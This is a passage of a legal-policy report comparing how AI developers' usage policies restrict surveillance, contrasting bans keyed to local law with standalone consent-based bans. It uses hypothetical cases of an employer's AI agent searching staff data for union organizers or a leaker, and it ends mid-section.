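# Surveillance clauses in AI usage policies: banning only unlawful monitoring, or banning monitoring outright

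## What is a surveillance clause in an AI usage policy, and in what two ways can it be written?

A developer, meaning a company that makes an AI model, usually publishes a usage policy when it offers the model to the public. The policy sets contractual rules on what customers and users may do with the model, and some developers call it an acceptable use policy. It typically forbids malware, fraud, harassment and sexual material involving children. A surveillance clause is a rule in the policy that restricts using the model to watch people, whether by following their movements, reading their messages, or combining data about them to judge what they are like or predict what they will do.

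Developers write this clause in two ways. Some forbid only monitoring that local law already prohibits. Others forbid a kind of monitoring, such as tracking people without their consent, even where local law allows it. If a company has staff in several countries, the first wording can forbid a search of employees' messages in one office and permit the same search in another.

### How the policy binds

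A usage policy is a web page that becomes binding only through a contract. According to Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, developers either include the policy in their terms of service or write the restrictions into the copyright license for a downloadable model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include the usage policy by saying it is "incorporated by reference", which means that a separate document is treated as part of the contract. A business accepts these terms by consenting online or by starting to use the service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also include the policy, and they take effect when a person accesses the product.

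When an employer buys access to a model, the employer is the customer, and a personnel manager who types requests into it is an end user. Anthropic's commercial terms require both to follow the usage policy and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Similarly, under the business contract that OpenAI offered from May 2025, the customer promises not to break the policies or let its end users break them.

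The people an employer monitors are normally not parties to this contract. OpenAI made this explicit in the May 2025 version, which gives no third party any right or cause of action. An employee who discovers that an employer has used a model to read staff email may complain to the developer or sue the employer under whatever law applies, but only the developer can enforce the surveillance clause, and it may choose not to.

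The developer takes on few obligations under the policy. It writes the rules and can change them; the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026. The developer can also waive the rules. OpenAI grants chosen partners case-by-case exceptions, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to certain government customers. So an "outright" ban applies to customers, and the developer can still exempt particular ones.

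A customer that breaks the policy mainly risks losing the service. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit access, suspend it or end it, and mere suspicion of a violation is enough for any of these steps. Its commercial terms add a financial risk. If a third party brings a claim against Anthropic over a use that violated the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay the resulting judgment, and the contract's usual cap on liability does not apply to that duty. Under World Labs' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), any violation counts as a material breach of the contract, though the customer may appeal to a staff member who had no part in the original decision. (World Labs is a San Francisco company whose services generate 3D environments, among other things.)

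These consequences are separate from legal ones. A customer can lose its account over a legal use. Complying with the policy also doesn't make a use legal, which is why OpenAI warns that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

Developers publish separate documents about what the model itself should do or refuse. OpenAI explains its Model Spec in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, covers Anthropic's models. A usage policy instead sets out what the customer has promised not to do, so an employer can breach it even if the model complied with every request.

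### An early count

Surveillance clauses were uncommon when Klyman counted them in April 2024. Klyman started from a list of model developers and looked for binding restrictions in each one's terms of service, then in its model license, then in any separate document that either of these made binding. Klyman read the resulting policies from 30 developers line by line and built categories from their language, assigning a restriction to a category only where the wording was nearly identical. Klyman then recorded whether each policy explicitly mentioned each of 127 distinct restrictions.

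Of the 30 policies, 26 named disinformation, 26 named harassment and 21 named privacy. Seven named surveillance, the same number as named weapons. In the text, Klyman names five developers that restricted some form of surveillance: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and AI2, a US research institute. Their clauses had little in common. Google's covered tracking people without their consent, whereas AI2's singled out "military surveillance", which would not cover an employer's search of its own staff.

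The low figure understates how many policies restrict surveillance, because all 30 policies in the same paper prohibited content that violates the law. Every policy therefore already had something like a ban on unlawful monitoring, and a customer who used a model for illegal spying was in breach even if the developer was one of the 23 with no surveillance clause. Adding a clause that bans only unlawful surveillance makes the existing ban clearer and more emphatic but does little to widen it. To forbid monitoring that the law permits, a developer has to write a broader clause.

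The count is now out of date. OpenAI alone has revised its policies three times since then, and the sample did not include World Labs. The count is still useful as a baseline, but it doesn't show whether a ban depends on local law, because its ones and zeros record only whether a policy mentions surveillance.

### Two tests

We call the act in question A. It might be reading an employee's chat messages, or using office door records to map who meets whom.

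A lawfulness-keyed clause forbids monitoring that the law of the relevant place forbids. World Labs, for example, bans "unlawful monitoring, tracking, or surveillance of individuals". Without the word "unlawful", the clause would forbid all monitoring of individuals, including a parent's use of a baby camera. As written, nobody can apply it without first knowing whether the law forbids the monitoring in question.

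A standalone clause forbids any act that fits its description, unless a qualifier exempts the act. For example, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids generating or distributing content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". The description is tracking or monitoring people, and the qualifier is consent. To apply the clause, one needs to know what the customer did and whether the people agreed to it. On the clause's plain wording, a statute that lets employers monitor staff without asking them makes no difference.

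Google's ban on tracking without consent appears to cover lawful tracking as well as illegal tracking. The item just above it gives the example of using personal data "without legally-required consent", but the tracking item omits "legally-required", which Google could have repeated if it wanted the law to decide when consent is necessary. A customer could argue that the item covers only illegal tracking because it is under a heading about "dangerous or illegal activities", but the difference in wording makes that reading hard to sustain.

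The standalone clause is often the stricter of the two, but not always. If local law lets an employer read staff chats without asking, Google's wording forbids what World Labs' wording permits. But suppose a country forbids employers to read private messages even when the employee agrees, on the grounds that people rarely feel free to refuse their boss. If staff click "I agree", Google's clause no longer applies, but the monitoring is still unlawful, so World Labs' clause still forbids it. In practice, Google's general ban on illegal activity covers this case, which is one reason policies tend to carry both kinds of rule.

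One policy can contain both kinds of clause, so the labels apply to clauses rather than companies. World Labs bans only unlawful monitoring, but it forbids the exploitation of children "whether or not prohibited by Applicable Law", so the company knew how to write a ban that goes beyond the law.

Both tests contain a term that needs care. In the lawfulness-keyed test, it is "the relevant place". A contract typically names the law that governs the contract itself. For Anthropic's business customers, this is Irish law if they are in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and Californian law if they are elsewhere. That law determines how to read the contract in a dispute between developer and customer. It does not make Californian privacy law apply to the monitoring of an accountant in Dubai. Whether that monitoring is lawful depends on the law that applies to it, which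 will usually include the law of the country where the employee works.

The qualifier is the difficult part of the standalone test, because "without consent", "without authorization" and "without notification" look similar but set different requirements. Consent means that the person agreed, while notification means only that somebody told them, so an employer can notify staff about monitoring that all of them oppose. Authorization is vaguer, because it may refer to permission from the person watched or from whoever owns the system. As of April 2026, Anthropic's guidance on AI agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, prohibited monitoring people's online activities "without notification or consent", which an employer could try to satisfy with a single announcement.

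### One employer, two requests

This report uses two running cases to illustrate the effects of these wordings. Both involve the same company, which has staff in the United States, Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates, where labor and privacy laws differ widely. The company is a customer of an AI developer and uses an AI agent, a model that can carry out multi-step tasks by operating software itself. The agent has access to company email, internal chat, badge records of who entered which part of a building and when, and logs of who opened which document.

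In the union case, managers have heard that some employees are trying to organize a union, and they ask the agent for a list of the likely organizers. The agent could search chats for talk of pay and meetings, look at who writes to whom, and check badge records to see who was in the same room after hours.

In the leak case, a journalist has published a story based on the company's internal documents, and managers ask the agent to name the employee who most likely leaked them. The agent could check the document logs to see who opened the files in the weeks before publication, then read those people's messages for signs of contact with the press.

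The employer, the agent, the data and the four countries stay the same throughout, so any difference in outcome between the cases must come from the aim of the search, local law or the wording of the clause. A company has an obvious interest in finding out who leaked its confidential papers. Its interest in knowing who wants a union is harder to defend, and it would most likely use such a list to put pressure on the people named. A clause that treats the two requests alike may be simple to apply, but some people will find it too harsh on the leak search or too lenient on the union search.

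Each request involves both monitoring and profiling, which means combining or analyzing data about a person to evaluate, classify or predict something about them. The agent reviews what employees wrote and where they went, then makes a guess about named individuals that may be wrong. Neither request involves breaking into anything, since the employer runs the systems and gave the agent its access, so rules against hacking do little to protect the staff. For example, Anthropic bans tools that intercept communications only when the system's owner has not authorized them, and in both cases the owner is the employer.

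The last fixed fact is that the company has told nobody about either search, although its staff handbook has a general line that the company may monitor its systems. Monitoring is covert if the people watched have not been told about it, and readers could disagree about whether the handbook line told them. The employer will point out that everyone received the handbook and that nobody who uses a company mailbox should be surprised. An employee will answer that a sentence about "systems" is no warning that software will go through a year of messages and door records looking for union supporters. Even if the line does amount to notice, it is not necessarily consent, since employees may have received the handbook without anyone asking them to agree to it.

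## What do the main developers' policies say?

How much the handbook line helps the employer depends on which developer's policy the employer accepted, and seven developers' policies are worded very differently.

OpenAI's usage policy took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's is dated November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The current *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the SpaceX company that makes the Grok models and used to publish as xAI, took effect on August 14, 2026.

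The other policies are older. World Labs last modified its policy on November 12, 2025, and Google was still publishing its December 17, 2024 version in August 2026. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* reached version 2.0 on April 1, 2025. Microsoft holds customers to the latest version, so an employer should check for a newer one before relying on version 2.0. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covers one generation of models, which customers can download and run themselves.

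Which policy applies can also depend on where the employer bought access. Anthropic's policy still applies when a customer uses its models through a cloud provider or reseller, but a company that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service has to follow Microsoft's code.

The last column of the table names the person whose agreement would take an act outside the ban.

| Developer | Date of text | Wording | Kind of clause | Qualifier | Whose permission counts |
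|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nov. 20, 2026 | "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" | Standalone | "without their authorization" | The person concerned |
| OpenAI | Nov. 20, 2026 | "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior, personal traits" | Standalone | None | Nobody's |
| Anthropic | Nov. 12, 2026 | "Violate privacy rights as defined by applicable privacy laws" | Lawfulness-keyed | None | Depends on the law |
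| Anthropic | Nov. 12, 2026 | "Target or track a person or their property" | Standalone | "without that person's consent" | The person tracked |
| Anthropic | Nov. 12, 2026 | "assign scores or ratings to individuals" | Standalone | "without notification or their consent" | The person scored, though notice may be enough |
| Microsoft | Apr. 1, 2025 | "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment of a person" | Lawfulness-keyed | None | Depends on the law |
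| Microsoft | Apr. 1, 2025 | "ongoing surveillance" or "persistent tracking" | Standalone | "without the individual's valid consent" | The person watched |
| Google | Dec. 17, 2024 | "using personal data or biometrics" | Lawfulness-keyed | "without legally-required consent" | The person concerned, if the law requires consent |
| Google | Dec. 17, 2024 | "Tracks or monitors people" | Standalone | "without their consent" | The person watched |
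| Meta | 2025 | "infer private or sensitive information about individuals" | Lawfulness-keyed | Unless the customer has the right under "applicable law" | Depends on the law |
| World Labs | Nov. 12, 2025 | "unlawful monitoring, tracking, or surveillance of individuals" | Lawfulness-keyed | None | Depends on the law |
| World Labs | Nov. 12, 2025 | "social scoring systems" | Standalone | Only if they cause "detrimental or unfavorable treatment" | Nobody's |
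| SpaceXSI | Aug. 14, 2026 | "violates a person's privacy" | Unclear | None | Not stated |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba also restrict how their models are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) groups the rules for several downloadable models under broad headings. It lists restrictions on personal data, automation and discrimination in DeepSeek's license, and rules on high-risk uses in the usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen models. A heading such as "personal data" doesn't show whether a restriction depends on the law or on consent, so the headings aren't enough to tell which kind of surveillance clause either developer wrote.

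Another weakness of Qwen's arrangement is that a company could download the models and use them for years without learning that the usage policy exists. The models come with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, and the documents that describe each model don't mention the policy.

### Clauses that leave the question to the law

Microsoft's item 16 and World Labs' clause let a customer monitor people unless a law forbids it. Meta has the opposite default, under which customers may not collect, process or infer private or sensitive information about individuals unless they have "obtained the right to do so in accordance with applicable law". The two defaults should lead to the same result in a country where every use of personal data needs a legal basis. The results may differ where no law covers the monitoring, because Meta's customer would have no statute to point to and would have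 to argue that the absence of a law amounts to permission.

Meta's clause regulates information and doesn't mention monitoring. Because it includes the word "infer", it covers a model's inference about an employee's health as well as a medical record.

Anthropic's lawfulness-based clause covers only privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws". If only a labor statute forbade an employer to spy on union organizers, the clause would not apply, and the prohibition would have to come from Anthropic's general rule against violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". World Labs' clause does not have this gap, because monitoring can be "unlawful" under any kind of statute.

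Microsoft's code also requires customers to give notices and obtain consents for processing data, including data about third parties, but only where applicable law requires them. An employer in a country that requires notice would therefore break the code by not telling employees about monitoring, even if the monitoring itself were legal.

SpaceXSI's policy is harder to classify. Its ban on violating a person's privacy appears under the instruction "Comply with the law", but that instruction also covers "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities". The policy also forbids stalking and doxing, which means publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment. It defines none of these terms, never mentions monitoring and does not specify whether the affected person's consent matters. A customer could argue that the privacy ban covers only breaches of privacy law, and SpaceXSI could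 reply that this reading would make the word "harmful" redundant.

The business contract partly fills this gap. In SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the customer promises that, to the best of its knowledge, it has every consent needed to submit its data and that the data complies with all applicable laws. This promise covers staff emails that an employer submits to Grok, but it concerns the employer's right to submit them more than why it searches them.

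### Clauses that ask whether the person agreed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each have a clause that depends on permission from the person being monitored. OpenAI uses the vaguer word "authorization", in the phrase "individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization", but "their" most naturally refers to the individuals. On that reading, an employer can't authorize the monitoring on its employees' behalf merely because it owns the mail server.

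The clauses differ more in what they cover. OpenAI's protects only "private or sensitive" information, so people could first dispute whether a message about a late delivery is either. Microsoft's item 17 covers ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking, and real-time or near-real-time identification. A single search through last year's messages might not count as any of these activities.

Anthropic's clause forbids tracking people without consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations, whether the customer does so in real time, on an ongoing basis or "through analysis of previously collected data". It therefore still applies to an employer who tracks staff without consent using month-old logs. Because the clause lists "associations", it also covers monitoring who meets or writes to whom, even if nobody reads the messages.

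Anthropic then lists activities that the section doesn't prohibit, including tracking that people have agreed to (such as fraud checks on a financial account), aggregated or anonymized analysis, content moderation, authorized security research and journalism. Internal workplace investigations are not on the list. An employer might describe a search of staff messages as security work, but the exemption covers "authorized security research", and looking for a particular employee is not obviously research. The exemptions don't apply when a customer uses a listed activity for a prohibited purpose.

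Microsoft's clause requires "valid" consent, and privacy law is the obvious place to look for a test of validity. If local law treats an employee's agreement as invalid, Microsoft can say that the employer never had valid consent. The clause would therefore depend partly on local law, though it would still forbid monitoring that the law allows without consent.

### Clauses that permission does not switch off

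OpenAI's second group of privacy rules lists what users "may never use our services for". One rule bans judging or sorting people by their social behavior, character or biometric data, and gives social scoring, "profiling" and inferring sensitive attributes as examples. It has no exception for consent or lawful uses, though OpenAI includes exceptions in nearby rules. The ban on facial recognition databases applies only "without data subject consent", and the ban on inferring emotions at work exempts uses for medical and safety reasons.

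Read literally, the classification rule would forbid much ordinary management. For example, a manager who asks ChatGPT to help assess how well an employee works with colleagues is evaluating a person by social behavior. But the same policy forbids automating high-stakes employment actions only when no human reviews them, so OpenAI evidently expects customers to use its models in some employment decisions. A narrower reading of the classification rule would reconcile the two rules, and the examples in brackets give that reading some support, although one of them, "profiling", is a broad term.

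Item 8 of Microsoft's policy forbids social scoring and "predictive profiling" that would lead to discriminatory, unfair, unfavorable or otherwise harmful treatment of people. This would bar an employer from predicting which employees will cause trouble and passing them over for promotion, even if they had consented beforehand. Item 11 bans inferring sensitive information about people without their explicit consent, except for certain lawful uses by public authorities.

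World Labs is less permissive than its ban on "unlawful monitoring" suggests. It forbids scoring people on social behavior or predicted personality if the scoring causes detrimental treatment, even where the law allows it. It also bans "High-Risk Uses", which it defines to include uses that pose significant risks to fundamental rights. Lawful monitoring could still violate the second ban, although "significant risks" is open to interpretation.

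Anthropic forbids customers to compile dossiers on people or identify anonymous people if the purpose is to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". A second rule forbids them to sell, license or disclose profiles built from several sources to third parties without the awareness and agreement of the people profiled, but only if they do so to further another prohibited use. An employer that keeps its profiles in-house would probably not breach the second rule, but it could still breach the first.

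Some of these bans derive from laws they don't mention. Microsoft says it designed its code to align better with emerging regulation such as the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's ban on inferring emotions at work has the same medical and safety exceptions as that Act. A developer can in this way apply a European rule to customers in Texas or Dubai.

Four of the seven developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and World Labs) have some clauses on watching or scoring people that ban only unlawful conduct, and others that apply whether or not the conduct is lawful. OpenAI's privacy rules all apply regardless of the law. Meta's rule on personal information depends on the law, but Meta also bans "unlawful or harmful conduct" in the provision of employment, which covers some lawful conduct too. Customers must obey every clause, so a clause that bans only unlawful monitoring does not permit an employer to do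 what another clause forbids.

### Anthropic's policy and its article on agents

Anthropic's policy forbids tracking people without their consent, but its help article on agents forbids monitoring or tracking them "without notification or consent".

The article's phrase about notification or consent has two possible meanings. If either one is enough, an employer can tell its staff about the monitoring and go ahead over their objections. If both are required, the employer also needs their agreement. The first reading is more natural. People can't meaningfully consent to monitoring they haven't heard about, so if consent were always necessary, the word "notification" would add little.

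The usage policy should prevail where it conflicts with the article. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the article, describes it as supplementary guidance that is "not meant to replace or supersede our Usage Policy". An employer that gave notice but never asked for consent would therefore still breach the tracking clause, though it would have a fair complaint if it had followed the document Anthropic wrote specifically for people using agents.

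Anthropic's article had the same wording in April and on July 24, 2026, before the policy of November 12 spelled out the consent requirement in more detail. The policy is also inconsistent, because its rule on scoring people for trustworthiness or social behavior covers scoring done "without notification or their consent". Notice may therefore be enough for scoring, even though it is not enough for tracking.

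The article is stricter than the policy on profiling. It forbids using agents to create profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, with no exception for notice, consent or in-house use. An article meant to illustrate the policy probably can't add a prohibition to it, but a cautious customer would follow both.

### Human review and disclosure in decisions about workers

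Anthropic has separate requirements for what it calls High-risk AI Recommendations, which include using its models to help judge a worker. In employment, the category covers screening and ranking candidates, hiring, promoting, setting pay or shifts, and "evaluating a worker's performance or behavior", which extends to disciplining, suspending and dismissing people.

First, a qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation before the employer acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, any license the law requires for the activity, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. A manager who approves fifty dismissals in a minute would struggle to show that the review was meaningful.

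The employer must also tell the affected worker clearly that AI produced the recommendation behind the decision, but doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. Anthropic waives human review for some wholly favorable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for any employment decision, so even a promotion needs a reviewer.

The requirements don't apply to internal research, summarization or analysis that is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". An employer could call an agent's list of suspects internal analysis and say that managers made the decision themselves. That argument would be more convincing if the managers gathered other evidence than if they fired the first person on the list the next morning.

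These requirements don't make forbidden monitoring acceptable. Anthropic's prohibitions apply to all users and uses, so tracking an employee who never consented is still prohibited, even with a human reviewer. Disclosing AI's role in a decision also reveals much less than disclosing monitoring. If an employer searches the messages of 400 people and disciplines one, only that one has to learn that AI was involved.

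Other developers also restrict automated employment decisions. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that companies' examples of high-stakes uses were largely the same. But their safeguards vary:

- OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes employment actions.
- Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that have a material detrimental impact on individual rights.
- Microsoft requires appropriate human oversight, and its customers must also disclose when AI generates a decision or action.
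- World Labs allows automated decisions with significant effects on people if they comply with applicable law.
- SpaceXSI bans high-stakes automated decisions about employment without specifying what kind of human involvement would make a decision acceptable.

### How the wording has changed

OpenAI's revisions moved toward relying on the law and then away from it. OpenAI's changelog describes the January 2024 revision as clearer and more specific to each service, and the January 2025 revision as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws". The second description suggests a greater reliance on law, but a one-line summary is weak evidence about any particular clause. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted an earlier OpenAI rule against "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". An employer could claim that it had authorized the monitoring itself,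 and a police force could claim that a court had.

OpenAI's usage policy of October 29, 2025 required authorization from the people being monitored. It also banned classifying people by their behavior or traits, with no exception for lawful uses. Under both rules, whether a use is allowed depends less on local law.

OpenAI's November 2026 revision left the two privacy rules unchanged (*November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026) but broadened the rule on human review. That rule used to cover high-stakes "decisions" and now covers high-stakes "actions", including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or interests. The broader word suits agents, which can do things to people without anyone making a formal decision. For example, an agent might now need human review before locking an employee under suspicion out of every company system.

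Anthropic has combined both kinds of clause since at least 2023. Its policy of September 15, 2023 protected privacy rights "as defined in applicable privacy law" and forbade tracking a person's location, behavior or communication without consent. It also barred businesses from "covertly tracking, targeting, or surveilling individuals", including by gathering information on a person or group to report on their identity. This wording fits a secret search for union organizers unusually well.

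By June 6, 2024, Anthropic had dropped its separate rule for businesses. Its new tracking clause applied to everyone and still required consent, but it covered a person's location, emotional state or communication and no longer mentioned behavior. A customer who recorded employees' habits without reading their messages or following their movements would have had a stronger case that the policy allowed it than under the previous version.

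Anthropic announced its next revision in August 2025, effective September 15. It presented the changes to its law enforcement rules as clarifications and said it still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. The 2026 policy adds movements, online activities, associations and previously collected data to the 2024 tracking clause. Each addition extends a ban that applies even where monitoring is legal, so the policy moves further from the law. The scoring rule became less strict. It had no qualifier in 2023 and 2024, but the 2026 version allows an exception for notice or consent. That exception depends on what the customer told people or what those people agreed to, so a statute permitting the scoring would not trigger it.

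The employment rules have changed more often. In 2023 Anthropic banned automated employment decisions by businesses. In 2024 it allowed its models to inform such decisions if a qualified professional reviewed them. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* explained that these decisions can significantly affect individuals and require specialized expertise. But the 2024 disclosure rule protected "customers or end users", which normally doesn't include an employee under investigation.

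In 2025 Anthropic specified that the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. This left it unclear whether employers had to follow them when judging their own staff. The 2026 policy makes clear that they must, because it lists discipline and dismissal and gives the person affected by the decision the right to disclosure.

xAI's change was smaller. In January 2025, xAI listed violations of privacy among "illegal activities". SpaceXSI's text of August 2026 places them among activities that are "illegal, harmful, or abusive", which gives the company a basis for acting against an invasion of privacy that no law prohibits.

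## How does a ban on unlawful monitoring decide a case?

A ban on "unlawful monitoring", like the one in World Labs' policy, contains no legal standard of its own, so whoever applies it has to determine which country's law applies, find the relevant statute, and then judge the facts under it.

### Which country's law applies

A company can have its head office in Chicago, an employee in Munich and its email on a server in Singapore. All three countries may have rules about reading that email. Each country decides how far its own law reaches, so the governing law named in the developer's contract doesn't settle which of those rules apply. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Choice-of-Law Clauses*, the parties to a contract choose its governing law to reduce uncertainty about their own disputes.

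The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, can apply to organizations outside the EU. It covers any organization that meets either of the two main tests in Article 3. The establishment test applies to organizations that handle personal data "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, such as an office or branch. The targeting test applies to organizations without an EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there.

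Under the establishment test, it doesn't matter where the server or the employee is. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019), the EU data protection authorities' common interpretation, give the example of a Stockholm drug company that handles all its clinical trial data at a branch in Singapore. The GDPR applies because the branch does this work in the context of the Stockholm company's activities. By the same logic, a German head office that orders a search of its Dubai staff's messages may have to obey the GDPR, even if the messages and the server are also in Dubai.

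However, the Board applies the tests to each processing activity separately, so an EU office does not bring all of a company's data under the GDPR. The law firm HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra territoriality* (2019) gives the example of an Australian company that runs human resources for a group that includes EU companies. The GDPR could apply to the EU data but not to the Australian employees' data.

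If a company has no EU establishment, whether the GDPR applies can depend on why it processes the data. The European Data Protection Board considers that a Monaco company doesn't monitor employees living in France and Italy by processing their data to pay them. An employer that searches chats to predict who will resign has a weaker argument that it isn't monitoring, because the GDPR's preamble treats profiling as a sign of monitoring. The preamble discusses tracking on the internet, but the Board includes tracking through other networks and devices, so internal chat and badge readers probably count. The person must be in the EU during the monitored behavior, but a short stay is enough. An American employee whose movements the company tracks during a week in Berlin could have GDPR protection for that week.

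An employer outside the EU doesn't come under the GDPR just by hiring a supplier in the EU. The supplier still has its own duties, including telling the employer immediately if it believes an instruction breaks EU or national data protection law. An AI developer that handles staff messages for employers through an EU office could have to give them that warning.

Labor law has different rules on territory. A court in an EU country would normally decide which country's law governs an employment contract under Article 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I. Employer and employee may choose the law themselves, but their choice can't remove the non-waivable protections the employee would have had without it. An engineer who works in Munich under a contract that names New York law, for example, keeps the German protections that can't be waived. If the parties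 choose no law, the law of the country where the employee habitually works normally applies, and working abroad temporarily doesn't change that. A week in Berlin therefore doesn't bring the American's employment contract under German law, even if the GDPR protects him that week.

The Belgian Federal Public Service Employment's *The determination of the law applicable to the employment contract* gives the example of a Dutch company that hires a sales representative to work permanently in Belgium under Dutch law. A Belgian court would still apply Belgium's mandatory rules if they were more favorable to the employee, for example on notice periods. Article 9 of Rome I also lets the court apply rules that Belgium considers crucial to its public interests, whatever law governs the contract. These can include labor rules backed by criminal penalties.

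Rome I binds only the courts of countries that are subject to it. A court in Dubai or Mumbai would use its own rules to select the governing law, so which law governs can depend on where the employee sues. A surveillance clause doesn't specify a court, so if nobody sues, the developer has to choose which country's choice-of-law rules to follow before it can decide which law to apply.

Anthropic's general rule on illegal acts is also hard to apply, because it forbids violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". The policy covers anyone who submits inputs, so "your jurisdiction" could mean the place where the manager types the request, where the company has its head office, or any place whose law binds the company. On the narrowest reading, a manager in Chicago could search Munich employees' messages in breach of German law without breaking this rule. That result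 would be odd, since German law is "applicable" in the ordinary sense, but the singular "jurisdiction" gives this reading some support.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* close most of this gap for business customers. They require the customer to comply with all laws applicable to its use of the service, and that sentence does not mention "your jurisdiction".

### Which laws count

Anthropic's privacy clause is limited to privacy laws, so somebody has to decide which laws those are. Suppose a country's only relevant rule is a section of its labor code that forbids employers from reading messages between employees. Someone could classify that section as labor law because of its title, or as privacy law because of its subject.

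American wildlife law offers a useful comparison. Under the Lacey Act, it is an offense to import wildlife that somebody took in violation of a foreign country's law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Lacey Act Offenses* (2025), the law that was broken must relate specifically to wildlife. A general import duty wouldn't count, even if it applied to animals, but a requirement to declare imported wildlife probably would.

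The same reading of "privacy laws" would include the section of the labor code about messages. It probably would not include a general ban on interfering with unions, even though spying on organizers is one way to interfere. The word "rights" narrows the clause further. An employer that must consult staff representatives before installing monitoring software breaks the law if it does not, but the representatives' right is arguably a right to be heard rather than a right to privacy.

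In both situations Anthropic would have to rely on the commercial terms or on its general rule, which leaves the doubt about "your jurisdiction". World Labs' monitoring clause has no such limit, and its general rule is broader still, covering any use that "facilitates" or "contributes to" a violation of applicable law. An employer that searched messages lawfully and then used the results to dismiss people illegally would breach the general rule but not the monitoring clause.

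Laws also differ in who can enforce them. If reading someone's messages is a crime, the state can prosecute the employer. If the employer has failed to complete a required assessment, a regulator may be able to fine it or order it to stop monitoring. The employer owes other duties only to the employee, such as a contractual promise not to open private mail, and a court will consider a breach only if the employee sues.

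"Unlawful" can cover more than crimes. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the Lacey Act, a breach of a hunting regulation can serve as the underlying violation even if it led only to a civil citation. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Larkin, 2015) objects to this breadth because an importer can face American criminal charges over a foreign rule that carries only a civil penalty, or over an error in required paperwork. An employer that lost its AI service because it forgot to complete an assessment could make a milder version of the same complaint.

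World Labs' policy lists unlawful monitoring among uses that "compromise or violate the legal rights" of a person, and the employer could argue that the ban does not cover a missing assessment, which may violate nobody's rights. But the item just above it forbids handling personal information in any manner that does not "strictly comply" with applicable law, so paperwork errors would be hard to excuse.

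Meta forbids "illegal or unlawful activity", and its list of examples ends with "any other criminal activity". A customer could therefore argue that only crimes count. That argument wouldn't help much against an employee with a civil claim, since Meta separately forbids violating third-party rights.

A broken promise is the hardest breach to classify. Lawyers usually distinguish breaking a contract from breaking a law, so an employer that breaks only its promise about private mail may not have violated any "laws or regulations" in Anthropic's sense, though it has probably violated the employee's rights in Meta's sense.

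### When nobody has settled whether the monitoring is lawful

Under some laws, someone has to weigh the facts of a case to decide whether monitoring is lawful. The GDPR, for example, lets a company use personal data for its legitimate interests unless the person's own interests or rights override them. Two careful lawyers could reach different conclusions about the same search, and often no court or regulator will have ruled on it.

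Monitoring can be unlawful even if no court has ruled on it. In a Lacey Act case, nobody needs to have been tried for the underlying violation, but prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it happened. A developer has no comparable procedure, so it matters whose opinion counts under the contract. World Labs may suspend or close an account if it determines "in our sole reasonable discretion" that the customer violated the policy. An employer could reasonably believe that the balance favored its search and still lose its account if World Labs reasonably concluded otherwise.

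Doubt about legality affects Meta's customers differently, because they need a legal right before they infer private information about people. An employer that never did the weighing would struggle to show that it had obtained that right. World Labs' monitoring clause, by contrast, applies only if somebody concludes that the search was unlawful.

Courts with far better resources can have trouble establishing another country's law. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. McNab* (2003) concerned Lacey Act convictions over lobsters from Honduras. Honduran officials told American investigators in letters and meetings that the lobsters had left the country illegally, and a senior legal official from the agriculture ministry testified that the rules were valid. American officials traveled to Honduras three times over the case. The Honduran government reversed its position after the convictions.

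The appeals court upheld the convictions by two votes to one. The majority held that American courts could rely on what Honduras had originally told them. Judge Fay, who dissented, didn't accept that Honduras had ever had a single position, because its former justice minister and its attorney general had been among those who disputed one of the rules before the trial. A developer that suspects a customer of an illegal search is unlikely to investigate foreign law nearly as thoroughly as these courts did.

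### One instruction, two answers

Suppose a personnel director in Chicago tells the agent to read a month of staff chats from the Chicago and Munich offices and list the people who seem likely to resign. Assume the law in Chicago allows the search and the GDPR forbids it.

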